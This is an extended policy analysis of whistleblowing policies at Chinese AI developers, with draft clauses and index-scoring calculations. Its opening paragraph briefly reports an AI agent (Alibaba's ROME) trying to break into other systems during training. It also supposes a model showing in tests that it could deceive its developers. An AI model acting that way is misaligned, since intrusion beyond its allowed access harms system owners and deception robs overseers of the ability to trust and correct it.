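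It is hardest to identify an official channel when the model stays inside the company. An AI agent that breaks into other systems during training, as Alibaba's ROME tried to do, plausibly endangers cybersecurity and so falls under Article 15. If a model only shows in tests that it could deceive its developers, no channel clearly applies. Chinese officials recognise such dangers in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a policy document from September 2025 that discusses loss of control and help with weapons. The framework also calls for a system for developers, service providers and technical institutions to share information about AI risks, but it is not binding and does not create a channel for employees.

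Employees have even fewer places to report a broken safety commitment. In 2024 Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, agreeing to publish a safety framework by early 2025. The Future of Life Institute still found none in 2026. An employee could report this to the market regulator if the company had used the commitment to advertise its products, because false commercial claims are illegal. Otherwise, no Chinese authority is responsible for enforcing the voluntary commitment.

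### California's SB 53

The Index has two items on outside reporting, one on telling staff about outside channels and one on protecting reports to AI safety bodies. In July 2026, Anthropic and Google got full marks on both. OpenAI and Meta scored well on the first and zero on the second. xAI, which has said its staff can warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, got 3 on the first and 0 on the second.

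SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers both cases that Chinese channels handle badly. Staff can report catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The listed causes include helping someone make a chemical weapon, and staff can report such a risk even if the company has broken no other law. The largest developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, so staff can report a breach of the framework to the state's attorney general or a federal authority as a violation of the act.

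The act also bans contracts that prevent such reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is similar to the mixed-motive rule that a Chinese company could adopt voluntarily, but the act sets a higher standard of proof.

The protection is narrower than it first appears. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who stumbles on a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the parameters active at each step by the number of training tokens and by six. For DeepSeek's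 V3 model, from late 2024:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about one thirtieth of the threshold. Newer Chinese models have probably used more, but it is uncertain whether any has crossed it.

### The EU AI Office and the safety institutes

The EU's AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language. They can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the office. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblowing directive has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

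The AI Act applies to models offered in the EU wherever the developer is based, so a report about Qwen or GLM could be within the EU AI Office's remit. The duties to assess and reduce serious risks apply only to the most capable models. A model is initially presumed to be in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A report about a smaller model might not describe a breach.

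AI safety institutes, such as the British one, can understand a technical warning better than most regulators, but an employee who writes to one may get no legal protection. China has comparable bodies, such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, headed by Yi Zeng, who sits on the Index's grading panel. A Chinese company could let staff consult such an institute without sending anything abroad. It would have to give permission explicitly, because the trade-secret exception covers reports to state bodies and a research institute may not count as one.

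### Staff inside and outside China

None of the foreign laws would do much to protect an engineer in Hangzhou. The engineer could submit a report to the AI Office, and the office might investigate the company, but a European court could hardly make a Chinese employer rehire an engineer it had fired. Chinese law may also punish the engineer for sending the evidence.

Liu Meng-Lin, a compliance officer at Siemens's Chinese subsidiary, said that the company had dismissed him for reporting suspected bribery internally. Although Siemens's shares traded in New York, as Alibaba's do now, a US federal appeals court held in 2014 that the anti-retaliation provision of the Dodd-Frank Act did not apply, because the events had taken place abroad. A foreign whistleblower can still receive a share of the penalties if a tip leads the Securities and Exchange Commission to impose more than $1 million, so an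 Alibaba employee in China could in principle be paid for a tip without being protected by US law against retaliation.

Employment protection usually depends on where a person works, so staff at a Chinese company's overseas office can be protected very differently from colleagues in China. SB 53 also covers foreign companies, so it would protect a safety researcher at an Alibaba office in California if Alibaba had crossed the compute threshold. The state's general whistleblower law would apply either way. An employee in Germany or France could rely on the national law implementing the EU directive. British law protects workers who disclose a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law, but it sets stricter conditions for reporting outside the employer. Singapore, where Alibaba Cloud has its international headquarters, has no general whistleblower statute.

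Even when an employee works in California or Germany, the evidence may be on a server in China. Describing what they saw at their own office is much less risky than downloading files from Hangzhou. Chinese citizens have more reason to be careful, because China's Criminal Law can apply to them abroad and they may want to go home.

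## A policy a Chinese company could publish, scored item by item

Chinese companies outside AI already publish whistleblowing policies. WuXi Biologics, a drug manufacturer listed in Hong Kong, has put a policy online in Chinese and English that covers anonymity, confidentiality, false reports, investigations and rewards. Sunny Optical, an optics maker also listed there, says in its *Annual Report 2025* that its audit committee and internal audit department run the reporting channels, and it promises to protect whistleblowers' personal safety and property.

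An AI developer could start from such a policy and add the AI-specific parts of American companies' policies. OpenAI's 13-page policy (OpenAI, 2026) covers both misconduct and AI safety, while Anthropic's public policy covers only breaches of its safety framework. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has published. Anthropic still scores higher on the Index, 5.7 to 5.4, because it averages 10 on the four AI-specific items and OpenAI averages 5.5. A policy that matched the higher of the two companies' scores on every item would score 6.9.

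### Draft clauses

The draft is for a mainland developer listed in Hong Kong, such as Z.ai. A company would need to publish it in Chinese as well, fill in the brackets and have a Chinese lawyer check it.

> **1. Who is protected.** This policy protects current and former employees, job applicants, interns, agency workers, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and anyone who helps another person make a report. It is part of the Company's staff rules. The Company will put the same promises in employment contracts, exit agreements, and contracts with suppliers and staffing agencies.

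OpenAI's main text covers everyone who provides services to the company, but it covers former staff and job applicants only in an appendix for the European Union, which is probably why OpenAI got 7 rather than 10 for protected persons. The last two sentences of the clause matter most under Chinese law, because staff rules bind the company only towards its own employees. Z.ai could add the promise to the integrity agreement it already asks suppliers to sign, which 30 percent had signed by the end of 2025.

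> **2. What you can report.** You can report any breach of the law or of Company rules. You can also report the following, even if nobody has broken a law:
> - a breach of the Company's safety framework, its internal safety policies or a public safety commitment;
> - safety test results that the Company has falsified or hidden from a regulator, an outside evaluator or the public;
> - poor risk assessment, weak safeguards or security, or pressure to release a model despite a serious risk;
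> - an attempt to conceal any of these.
>
> You need a reasonable belief, not proof.

The line on concealment adapts a clause from the whistleblowing policy for suppliers and other outsiders at HKEX, which runs the Hong Kong exchange. HKEX also requires whistleblowers to believe that the problem harms its reputation or the interests of its shareholders, investors or customers. An AI developer should leave that condition out, since a dangerous model can be profitable and harm people who have never dealt with the company.

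Chinese law generally allows such reports inside the company, but staff on a classified project need a separate instruction to report only to someone with access to the project.

> **3. Where to report.** You can report in writing, by phone or in person to:
> - the Compliance Department;
> - [Provider], an independent firm that runs a reporting website and phone line;
> - the independent directors on the audit committee, through a mailbox that no executive can open. This route is for reports about senior executives.
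>
> You do not have to give your name. The website gives you a code that lets you exchange messages with the investigator without revealing who you are. The Company will not try to identify you. If you give your name, only people who need it for the investigation will see it, unless the law requires the Company to disclose it.

This clause would also satisfy provision D.2.6 of Hong Kong's governance code, which calls for such a route to independent directors. HKEX uses a portal run by an outside firm and sends reports about its head of compliance to the chair of its audit committee. Its policy covers its mainland subsidiaries, which suggests that such a system can work there.

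The outside firm should store reports on the mainland because they may contain personal information or important data. Directors who live in Hong Kong should also be careful, because several mainland secrecy and data rules treat Hong Kong as outside the border. The company can authorise these directors to see its trade secrets, but it cannot waive the data rules. It should ask staff to upload evidence through the portal, because sending trade secrets to a private email account can itself be an infringement.

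OpenAI's reporting line lets the company exchange messages with anonymous reporters, but in July 2026 the institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way contact. A company that offers this feature should describe it in a separate sentence and mention it again in the survey.

> **4. No retaliation.** The Company will not punish or disadvantage anyone for making a report in good faith, helping with one or investigating one. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit, lower pay, lost shares, less access to computing power, removal from a project and refusal to renew a contract. For two years after a report, the Company will take such a step against the reporter only if someone outside the reporter's management chain approves it and the Company can show that it would have done the same without the report. The Company will check for retaliation every three months for at least a year after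 the investigation closes. The Company may punish a false report only if it proves that the reporter knew it was false.

OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. The exclusion is understandable, but a manager could describe much retaliation that way, so the draft requires the company to prove its reasons. OpenAI also says it may contact some reporters 30 to 45 days after a case closes. That period is too short to meet the Index's item on later monitoring.

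AIWI warns that American employment contracts usually let companies dismiss staff freely, whatever their whistleblowing policy says. The same policy may be easier to enforce in Beijing than in San Francisco, because Chinese employers need a legal ground for dismissal. A Hong Kong listing adds little protection. MinterEllison's *Hong Kong's Whistleblowing Laws* (2024) describes Hong Kong's rules as scattered across laws on subjects such as bribery, discrimination and employment.

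> **5. Investigation and appeal.** The Company will acknowledge your report in writing within seven days, update you every month and tell you the result within three months. The investigators will be independent of the team concerned, and at least one will have relevant technical expertise if the report is about AI safety. If your report concerns a model the Company is about to release, the independent directors will receive the report before the release. You can appeal the result to the independent directors within 30 days, and they can hire an outside expert.

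OpenAI has full marks for both deadlines, although it sets them only for reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It handles AI safety concerns in a separate review, which it says is not a formal investigation, and promises only to tell the reporter when the review has ended. The draft gives both kinds of report the same deadlines.

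AIWI also notes that OpenAI's policy lacks the monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires. The sentence about releases would earn no points, but it is useful because the company could launch the model well before the three months are up. Nothing in Chinese law prevents a company from making these promises, although it may have to withhold details of a classified case.

> **6. Reports to the authorities.** You can report to a Chinese authority at any time without telling the Company. Depending on the subject, you can contact:
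> - the Cyberspace Administration of China or its provincial office (12377 for AI services, 12387 for cybersecurity incidents);
> - the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, for software flaws;
> - the market regulator (12315), for false advertising;
> - the labour authorities (12333), for breaches of labour law;
> - the police (110), for crimes.
>
> You can also discuss AI risks in confidence with [named Chinese safety institute]. An appendix explains the rules for staff outside mainland China and for reports to foreign authorities.

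The first sentence follows OpenAI, which tells staff they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and do not have to notify the company first. OpenAI also has an appendix of local rules, which AIWI says covers the EU, India, Ireland, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates section is a useful model for China because it simply names the labour ministry, the police and other bodies that accept reports.

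The appendix should warn that Chinese law restricts sending data to foreign authorities. The company should also sign a confidentiality agreement with the safety institute, because the institute may not count as a state body under the trade-secret exception.

> **7. Confidentiality agreements.** No confidentiality agreement, non-disparagement clause, exit agreement or Company rule prevents a report under this policy. The Company gives up any claim against you for such a report, including under agreements you have already signed. You can give the recipient any Company trade secrets they need to assess the problem. The Company cannot permit disclosures that the law forbids, such as giving state secrets to people not entitled to see them.
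>
> **8. Public statements.** The Company will not discipline or sue you for an honest and lawful public statement about a danger if either you reported it to the Company and an authority and neither acted within three months, or the public faces an imminent danger. This promise does not cover disclosing confidential files or unpatched security flaws. It cannot protect you from the authorities or from claims by other people.

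Clause 7 gives up only what belongs to the company, so it should be lawful. Clause 8 is the riskiest in the draft, because officials could see it as encouraging staff to go to the press, and an employee could overestimate how much it protects them. A company that leaves it out loses at most 0.29 points. A narrow version can still earn some points. OpenAI got 5 out of 10 on public disclosure, apparently for its EU appendix, which describes the limited cases in which European law protects people who go public.

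> **9. Training, records and statistics.** All employees will take training on this policy every year, and managers and investigators will take a longer course. The Company will keep reports in a secure system that logs who opens them, and will delete them five years after the case closes unless the law requires otherwise. Each year it will publish the number of reports by subject, the share that were anonymous, the outcomes, the time taken, the number of appeals and retaliation complaints, and how satisfied reporters were. An outside auditor will test and certify the system every two years.

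China's Personal Information Protection Law generally bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary, so the company should record why it needs to keep the data for five years. It should also combine small categories in the statistics, because at a company with 937 employees, a line reading "biosecurity testing: 1 report" could identify the reporter. HKEX's head of compliance reports every disclosure to the audit committee each quarter, and a developer that did the same would have most of the figures it needed.

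ISO 37002, the main international standard on whistleblowing systems, is not suited to certification because it contains guidelines rather than requirements. An auditor could instead certify the company under ISO 37301, a broader compliance standard that covers raising concerns and that China has adopted as GB/T 35770.

### Which items Chinese law allows

This table sorts the Index's 29 items by whether a Chinese company could lawfully adopt them.

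| Group | Free to adopt | Possible in part | Blocked or risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | Protected persons, accessibility, multiple channels, anonymous two-way contact, ombudsperson, executive oversight, scope | External reporting | – |
| Protection from retaliation | Confidentiality, prohibited practices, later monitoring, good faith, handlers | NDA exceptions | Public disclosure |
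| Investigation | All five items | – | – |
| System governance | All five items | – | – |
| AI-specific provisions | Safety commitments, risk management | AI safety bodies, risk transparency | – |
| **Number of items** | **24** | **4** | **1** |

A company can fully meet all 24 free items, though some come with conditions, such as where it must store the data.

The four items in the middle column depend on who receives the information. A company can tell staff about Chinese authorities and protect reports to them, but it cannot promise the same for foreign authorities. It can waive its own NDAs but not the secrecy laws. It can protect reports to a Chinese regulator or safety institute, which is probably enough for a good mark on the AI safety bodies item. On the risk transparency item, staff can tell the company or a Chinese regulator that managers hid a test result, but they may not be free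 to send the result abroad.

Public disclosure is in the last column because the company can promise only that it will not itself act against the employee. The law does not forbid this promise, but most of the danger to the employee comes from outside the company.

### The scores

Suppose the institute gave no credit at all for the five items outside the first column and full marks for the other 24. The group averages would be:

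Channels: 7 × 10 ÷ 8 = 8.75

Protection: 5 × 10 ÷ 7 = 7.14

Investigation and system governance: 10 each

AI-specific provisions: 2 × 10 ÷ 4 = 5.00

Total: (8.75 + 7.14 + 10 + 10 + 5.00) ÷ 5 = 8.2

Secrecy law would therefore lower a Chinese company's score by at most 1.8 points out of 10. If the institute gave half marks for the five partial clauses, the total would be 9.1.

These totals assume that the company does several things that no company in the Index does. If it earned nothing for system governance, it would get:

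(8.75 + 7.14 + 10 + 0 + 5.00) ÷ 5 = 6.2

This is still higher than Anthropic's 5.7. The third and fourth rows of the table are more cautious estimates, in which the company only matches what leading companies already do. In the third row, it gets the best mark that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta has on each item, and in the fourth, it gets Anthropic's marks. The five exposed items stay at zero in both rows.

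| Case | Channels | Protection | Investigation | System governance | AI-specific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks on the 24 free items | 8.75 | 7.14 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 | **8.2** |
| The same, with nothing for system governance | 8.75 | 7.14 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | **6.2** |
| Best mark of the four leaders | 8.75 | 5.71 | 8.60 | 2.00 | 5.00 | **6.0** |
| Anthropic's marks | 7.00 | 5.71 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | **4.1** |

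The last case is the most realistic for a first attempt. Its score of 4.1 would put the company a little below Meta's 4.7 and far above Alibaba's current 0.5. Any credit for reports to Chinese authorities would narrow the gap with Meta.

The first case gives the highest score the company could get. It could get that score by publishing a policy without changing how it treats anyone, because the institute cannot check whether an investigator actually replies within seven days.

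### Why the governance grade might stay low

Panel members decide how much weight to give each governance indicator, so a member who cares most about how companies have treated their critics can give a good policy little weight.

This mattered a lot in the July 2026 grades, where four companies with quality scores between 4.7 and 5.7 got governance grades ranging from D+ to B. Anthropic, which got the B, is a public benefit corporation, and an independent trust can choose a growing share of its directors. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, which got a C. Google and Meta, which got a C- and a D+, are ordinary for-profit companies. The three Chinese developers are also for-profit, so a C- or D+ is a reasonable guess for one that adopted a policy of similar quality.

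According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers also found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. A Chinese company with a new policy would have no record under it. It could start building one with the yearly statistics in clause 9 and an anonymous staff survey. Reports might rise sharply in the first year as staff learned about the channels, and the company should explain this when it publishes the figures so that graders do not mistake the increase for a decline in safety.

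### Drafting errors

Some common wording would lose points or put employees at legal risk.

| Wording | Problem | Better |
|---|---|---|
| "Reporters must keep their report confidential." | It could stop staff from going to a regulator. HKEX requires secrecy even about the fact that someone has reported. | Ask for discretion, but state that reporters can speak to authorities and their own lawyer. |
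| "The Company's decision is final." | It earns nothing for appeals. HKEX has this rule too. | Allow an appeal to the independent directors. |
| "The Company can recover its costs from anyone who makes an unfounded report for personal gain." | It could punish an honest mistake by someone who hoped for a reward. | Punish only reports that the Company proves were knowingly false. |
| "This policy does not apply to matters of national security." | It blocks many lawful reports to Chinese regulators. | Name the legal categories, and explain who can receive each kind of report. |
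| "You can share evidence with any AI safety body." | An employee who sent trade secrets abroad might still face prosecution if a court read this as too vague to be permission. | Name the bodies, and say what staff can share. |
| "The law protects you from retaliation." | It is untrue for most reports about AI in China. | Describe the protection as the Company's own promise. |
| "We aim to respond promptly." | It sets no deadline that a grader or a court could apply. | Promise a reply within seven days and a result within three months. |
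| "See the internal compliance manual for details." | Outsiders cannot read the manual, so the policy misses the top transparency tier. | Put the whole procedure in the public text. |

Even Anthropic has left some doubt about the legal basis for its whistleblower protection. It states that it considers internal reports about breaches of its safety framework legally protected, but AIWI wanted to clarify which law Anthropic meant before commenting in depth.

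A company should also compare the new policy with its existing rules. OpenAI lists leaking to the media and taking documents outside its systems as misconduct, but makes an exception for taking documents where the law protects it. If a Chinese company's disciplinary code punishes every leak and every statement that harms the company's image, a manager could use it to dismiss someone the whistleblowing policy was meant to protect. The new policy should state that it overrides the code where the two conflict.

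The Chinese and English versions need to match. If the Chinese version prevails and protects only "employees", a broader list of protected people in the English version may earn points without protecting contractors.

### Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek

Alibaba could add AI safety to its existing anti-corruption policy. Alibaba Cloud should then consult its own staff and adopt the expanded policy under its own name, so that its engineers can rely on it.

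The group must also follow a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule that forbids impeding anyone from contacting the commission about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing an NDA. Alibaba could break that rule if it required staff to get the company's permission before contacting any foreign regulator. Alibaba should instead explain that Chinese law may require official approval before anyone sends data abroad, and that the company itself imposes no further restriction.

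Alibaba would probably gain the least in its governance grade, because the panel would still see its 2021 dismissals. It could improve its chances of a better grade by changing the disciplinary rules it used then and by applying clause 8 to complaints about harassment as well as AI.

Z.ai could adopt the draft most easily because its nine-member board already has an audit committee and three independent directors. It would mainly need to send reports to that committee instead of to senior managers, and it could publish the policy with its annual report due in spring 2027.

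Under clause 2, an employee could report on the day the policy took effect that Z.ai had broken its Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework. Z.ai would be wise to publish the framework first or set a date for it.

**DeepSeek**, which is unlisted, may have no independent directors to receive reports and hear appeals. If it adopted everything else but got nothing for executive oversight, an impartial recipient or appeals, the 8.2 in the first case would fall to 7.1:

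8.18 − 0.25 − 0.40 − 0.40 = 7.1

It could avoid most of this loss by giving those jobs to an outside law firm or a small panel of respected scientists. If it goes ahead with a Shanghai listing, it will need independent directors anyway.

DeepSeek could also improve its score just by answering the survey. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) shows that companies can say they have a non-public policy, explain why it is private and then answer the remaining questions. xAI chose this option in an earlier survey. DeepSeek would still be in the lowest transparency tier unless it published part of the policy, and staff could rely on the promises in its survey answers only if the company had also made them internally.

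## Whether the criteria should be adjusted for Chinese law

Z.ai scores zero both for not promising to acknowledge reports within seven days and for not protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies. Chinese law allows the company to promise an acknowledgment, but it restricts what staff can send to a safety body abroad. An index can treat the two zeros alike or make an allowance for the second because of the law.

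### The 2025 caveat and the institute's response

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai and DeepSeek failing overall grades, with the caveat that its Index favours Western norms such as self-governance. It added that companies in China had less need to regulate themselves because China already regulated advanced AI. It also acknowledged, as limitations of its method, that several indicators had limited applicability to Chinese companies and that language barriers might have affected its reading of sources.

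The institute's advice in that edition was also more lenient toward Z.ai and DeepSeek. It told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish a full whistleblowing policy, but did not tell the two Chinese companies to do so.

The December 2025 edition has no such caveat. The Future of Life Institute instead gave its graders a briefing on Chinese regulation, which it said "directly addresses the limitations" of the earlier method. It also added Yi Zeng, who is based in Beijing, to the panel and began recommending a whistleblowing policy to the Chinese companies. The results page lists "Chinese Regulatory Context" separately from the grades. The institute does not adjust any score for Chinese law, so each grader decides how much the context matters.

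The briefing gives panelists little help with whistleblowing. In the July 2026 governance section, its only guidance on the subject is one sentence saying that China has no framework for protecting whistleblowers. One panelist might excuse Z.ai for this reason, while another might conclude that its staff are in greater danger and lower the grade.

Most public criticism of the Index has been about other issues. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their model weights, a complaint the Chinese companies could also make. Outsiders can test open weights, but they can't see a test result that managers suppressed, so releasing weights does not replace whistleblowing. Axios also noted that several panelists are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk.

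No Chinese company or researcher seems to have published a detailed objection to the whistleblowing scores. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, none of the three Chinese companies immediately responded to requests for comment on the December edition, but neither did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The institute invites corrections by email, so Z.ai could send it the ESG report that the graders missed.

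### Reasons to adjust

The simplest argument for adjusting the criteria is fairness. The institute describes the Index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop AI, and obeying a secrecy law does not make a company irresponsible.

Adjusting the criteria might also help the Index influence companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. A mark that a company cannot lawfully earn gives it no reason to improve, and may give its managers an excuse to ignore the rest of the Index.

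A third argument is that the Chinese state does some of the work that whistleblowers do elsewhere. Developers must file public chatbots with the internet regulator and report serious incidents. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes measures from April 2026 that require companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects. Companies can also register for safety assessments by CAICT, a government-backed research institute, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In December 2025 the Index's reviewers commended Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, and said these gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western companies on some indicators.

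But these checks depend heavily on what the company discloses. An internal ethics committee sees what the project team shows it, and CAICT assesses companies that volunteer. If managers falsify a result before submitting it, an employee may be the only person who can tell the regulator.

The state may also be looking for other dangers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample test questions marketed as a supplement to a national standard on AI safety. Some test whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power. A model could answer all these questions correctly and still help someone make a pathogen. The institute's briefing in December 2025 said that no national regulation or standard explicitly addressed frontier AI risks.

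*Local detours on a narrow path*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that Chinese regulators also lack independence. In its example, the securities regulator blocked the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute in 2020 after pressure from the central authorities. The case suggests that a regulator can act very quickly when the leadership is worried, but an engineer whose warning is politically inconvenient has less reason to expect a quick response.

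State oversight therefore seems a good reason to credit Chinese companies for incident reporting, as the panel already does, but a weak reason to excuse them from protecting staff.

### Reasons not to adjust

A hospital that runs a GLM model wants to know whether anyone would find out if Z.ai had hidden a failed test. It makes little difference to the hospital whether staff kept quiet because the law required it or because a manager told them to. The Future of Life Institute calls whistleblowing policies a "last mile of defense", and an index that excused legally required silence would overstate how well that defense works.

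Such an index would also reward governments that restrict whistleblowing. If a country banned its engineers from reporting to any outside body, its companies would be excused from more items and their scores could rise.

If companies should not lose marks for not doing what the law forbids, perhaps they should not gain marks for doing what it requires either. California requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, and China requires labels on AI-generated content, yet companies get credit for both. The July 2026 recommendations to the Chinese companies are more critical, stating that each one's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". It would be more consistent to score the protection that exists, regardless of who deserves credit for it, and discuss responsibility separately.

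The cultural argument in the 2025 caveat looks weaker now. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments that closely resemble international ones. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that thirteen Chinese companies later signed commitments on the safety of AI agents. An industry alliance led the agent commitments, so they differ somewhat from rules a company writes for itself, but Chinese companies are used to making public promises that no law requires.

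An adjustment would also change very little at present. Only five of the 29 items are restricted or risky under Chinese law, and xAI and Mistral score almost as low without that law. Suppose a grader gave Z.ai the 0.63 that its ESG report might earn, then removed the five items from the calculation:

(1.57 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.40 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.71

Finding the ESG report would therefore add about 0.6 points, while adjusting for the law would add less than 0.1, so the institute should give more attention to the language barriers it mentioned in 2025 than to the legal ones.

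### A good policy that protects nobody

A company can also have an excellent policy that its staff are afraid to use. In its code of ethics, Alibaba promised not to retaliate. The code had been on file with the American securities regulator for seven years when the company dismissed Zhou in 2021. The institute concedes that its focus on documents "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". In a few weeks, a lawyer could draft most of the policy that would score 8.2, or the version without system governance that would score 6.2.

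**Statistics on reports** would be better evidence if they covered what happened to the people who made them. Since the raw number of reports is ambiguous, a company could also publish how many named reporters had left within a year. Z.ai lost 445 people in 2025 and had 937 at the end of the year, so roughly 32 percent of its staff left:

445 ÷ (445 + 937) = 32 percent

If ten people made reports, about three would probably have left anyway. Even with no retaliation, the chance that four or more would leave is about 40 percent, so four departures would be weak evidence of retaliation. The chance that eight or more would leave is only about 1 in 400. These estimates assume that, retaliation aside, reporters are as likely to leave as their colleagues, which may be wrong if unhappy staff report more often. At a company of Z.ai's size, a grader would probably need several years of figures.

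**Staff surveys** measure fear more directly, but whether a company meets the institute's 70 percent benchmark can depend on who answers. If 60 percent of staff respond and 80 percent of those say they can raise concerns without fear, the company can be sure of only 48 percent of its workforce:

0.60 × 0.80 = 48 percent

If everyone who did not respond also agreed, the figure would be 88 percent. Companies should therefore publish the response rate, and graders should be suspicious of a low one.

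Employees who do not trust the survey to be anonymous may also give the safe answer. One solution is to have each person privately toss a coin, answer "I am afraid to report" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether a person who says they are afraid means it or tossed heads. If 65 percent say they are afraid, about 50 points come from the coin. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30 percent of staff are afraid.

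Court outcomes are strong evidence about an individual case but a poor basis for comparing countries. Disputes in China are less likely to become public, so a score based on court cases would favour Chinese companies even if they treated whistleblowers no better.

The criteria on surveys and statistics need no adjustment for Chinese law, because a Chinese company can publish totals without revealing anyone's secrets. The institute could give these criteria more weight by capping the quality score at, say, 5 until a company publishes survey results or statistics. That would also lower the scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, none of which earns any points for measuring how well its system works.

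### Designs for the score

The table shows how different designs would affect Z.ai's quality score. The last column assumes that Z.ai adopts a policy that earns the same marks as Anthropic's on the 24 items that Chinese law does not restrict.

| Design | Z.ai today | Z.ai with the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| One absolute score | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| Restricted items left out | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Separate scores for company choice and legal setting | 0.0 for choice; weak legal setting | 5.8 for choice; weak legal setting |
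| Comply or explain, with no marks for explaining | 0.0 | 4.1, with up to five explanations |
| Credit for naming domestic authorities | 0.0 | 4.9 |

None of the designs helps Z.ai today, because the institute has given it no marks on any item.

**One absolute score** is the current system. It is easy to compare across countries, but readers can't tell how much of a low score a company could have avoided. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates the safety frameworks of twelve developers, offers a way to show this. It calculates that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would score 54 percent, triple the current median. The same calculation for whistleblowing takes the best July 2026 mark on each item:

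(10.00 + 8.43 + 8.60 + 2.00 + 10.00) ÷ 5 = 7.8

For a Chinese company that scored zero on the five restricted items, the figure would be 6.0. Printing both figures beside Z.ai's score would show that the law explains at most 1.8 points of the gap, and that Z.ai could close the rest by making promises that other companies have already made.

**Leaving out the restricted items** sounds fair but produces an odd ranking. With the new policy, Z.ai would get:

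(8.00 + 8.00 + 3.00 + 0 + 10.00) ÷ 5 = 5.8

That is slightly above Anthropic's 5.7, although Anthropic would make all the same promises and also protect reports to outside safety bodies. The institute could avoid this result by scoring every company on the same 24 items, but it would then stop rewarding Western companies for some of their most useful protections.

**Separate scores** for the 24 items and for the law avoid the problem. A grader could rate the law by asking whether it bans retaliation for reports of AI danger, whether an authority accepts such reports, whether the law overrides NDAs, and whether staff can consult outside experts. China would get a "no" on retaliation and a "partly" on the rest. Z.ai would score low on both, whereas Mistral would score low on its own choices but high on the law, which is a more serious criticism of Mistral than its single low score conveys.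 However, the institute would need lawyers from each country, and several legal ratings for a company with staff in several countries.

Under **comply or explain**, which Z.ai would know from Hong Kong's listing rules, a company would either adopt each promise or name the law that prevents it. Z.ai could cite secrecy or data law for parts of five items and would have to give another reason for the other 24. The explanations should not earn marks. If each accepted explanation earned half marks, a company that explained five items and promised nothing would score 0.9, nearly twice Alibaba's published score. Companies might also write "national security" beside every item, so the institute should accept an explanation only if the company cites a specific article of law and says which disclosures it blocks.

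**Credit for naming domestic authorities** requires the least change. The July 2026 wording on AI safety bodies already seems to allow it, but the institute has not told companies so. If Z.ai named the Chinese regulators and a safety institute that staff can approach, and protected reports to them, it could earn up to 0.25 points for external reporting and 0.5 for AI safety bodies. A regulator in China or elsewhere could bury an unwelcome report, but an employee with a protected route to a regulator is still better off than one with no outside route. The institute could adopt this rule in its next edition while keeping the absolute score, and publish companies' legal explanations beside that score.
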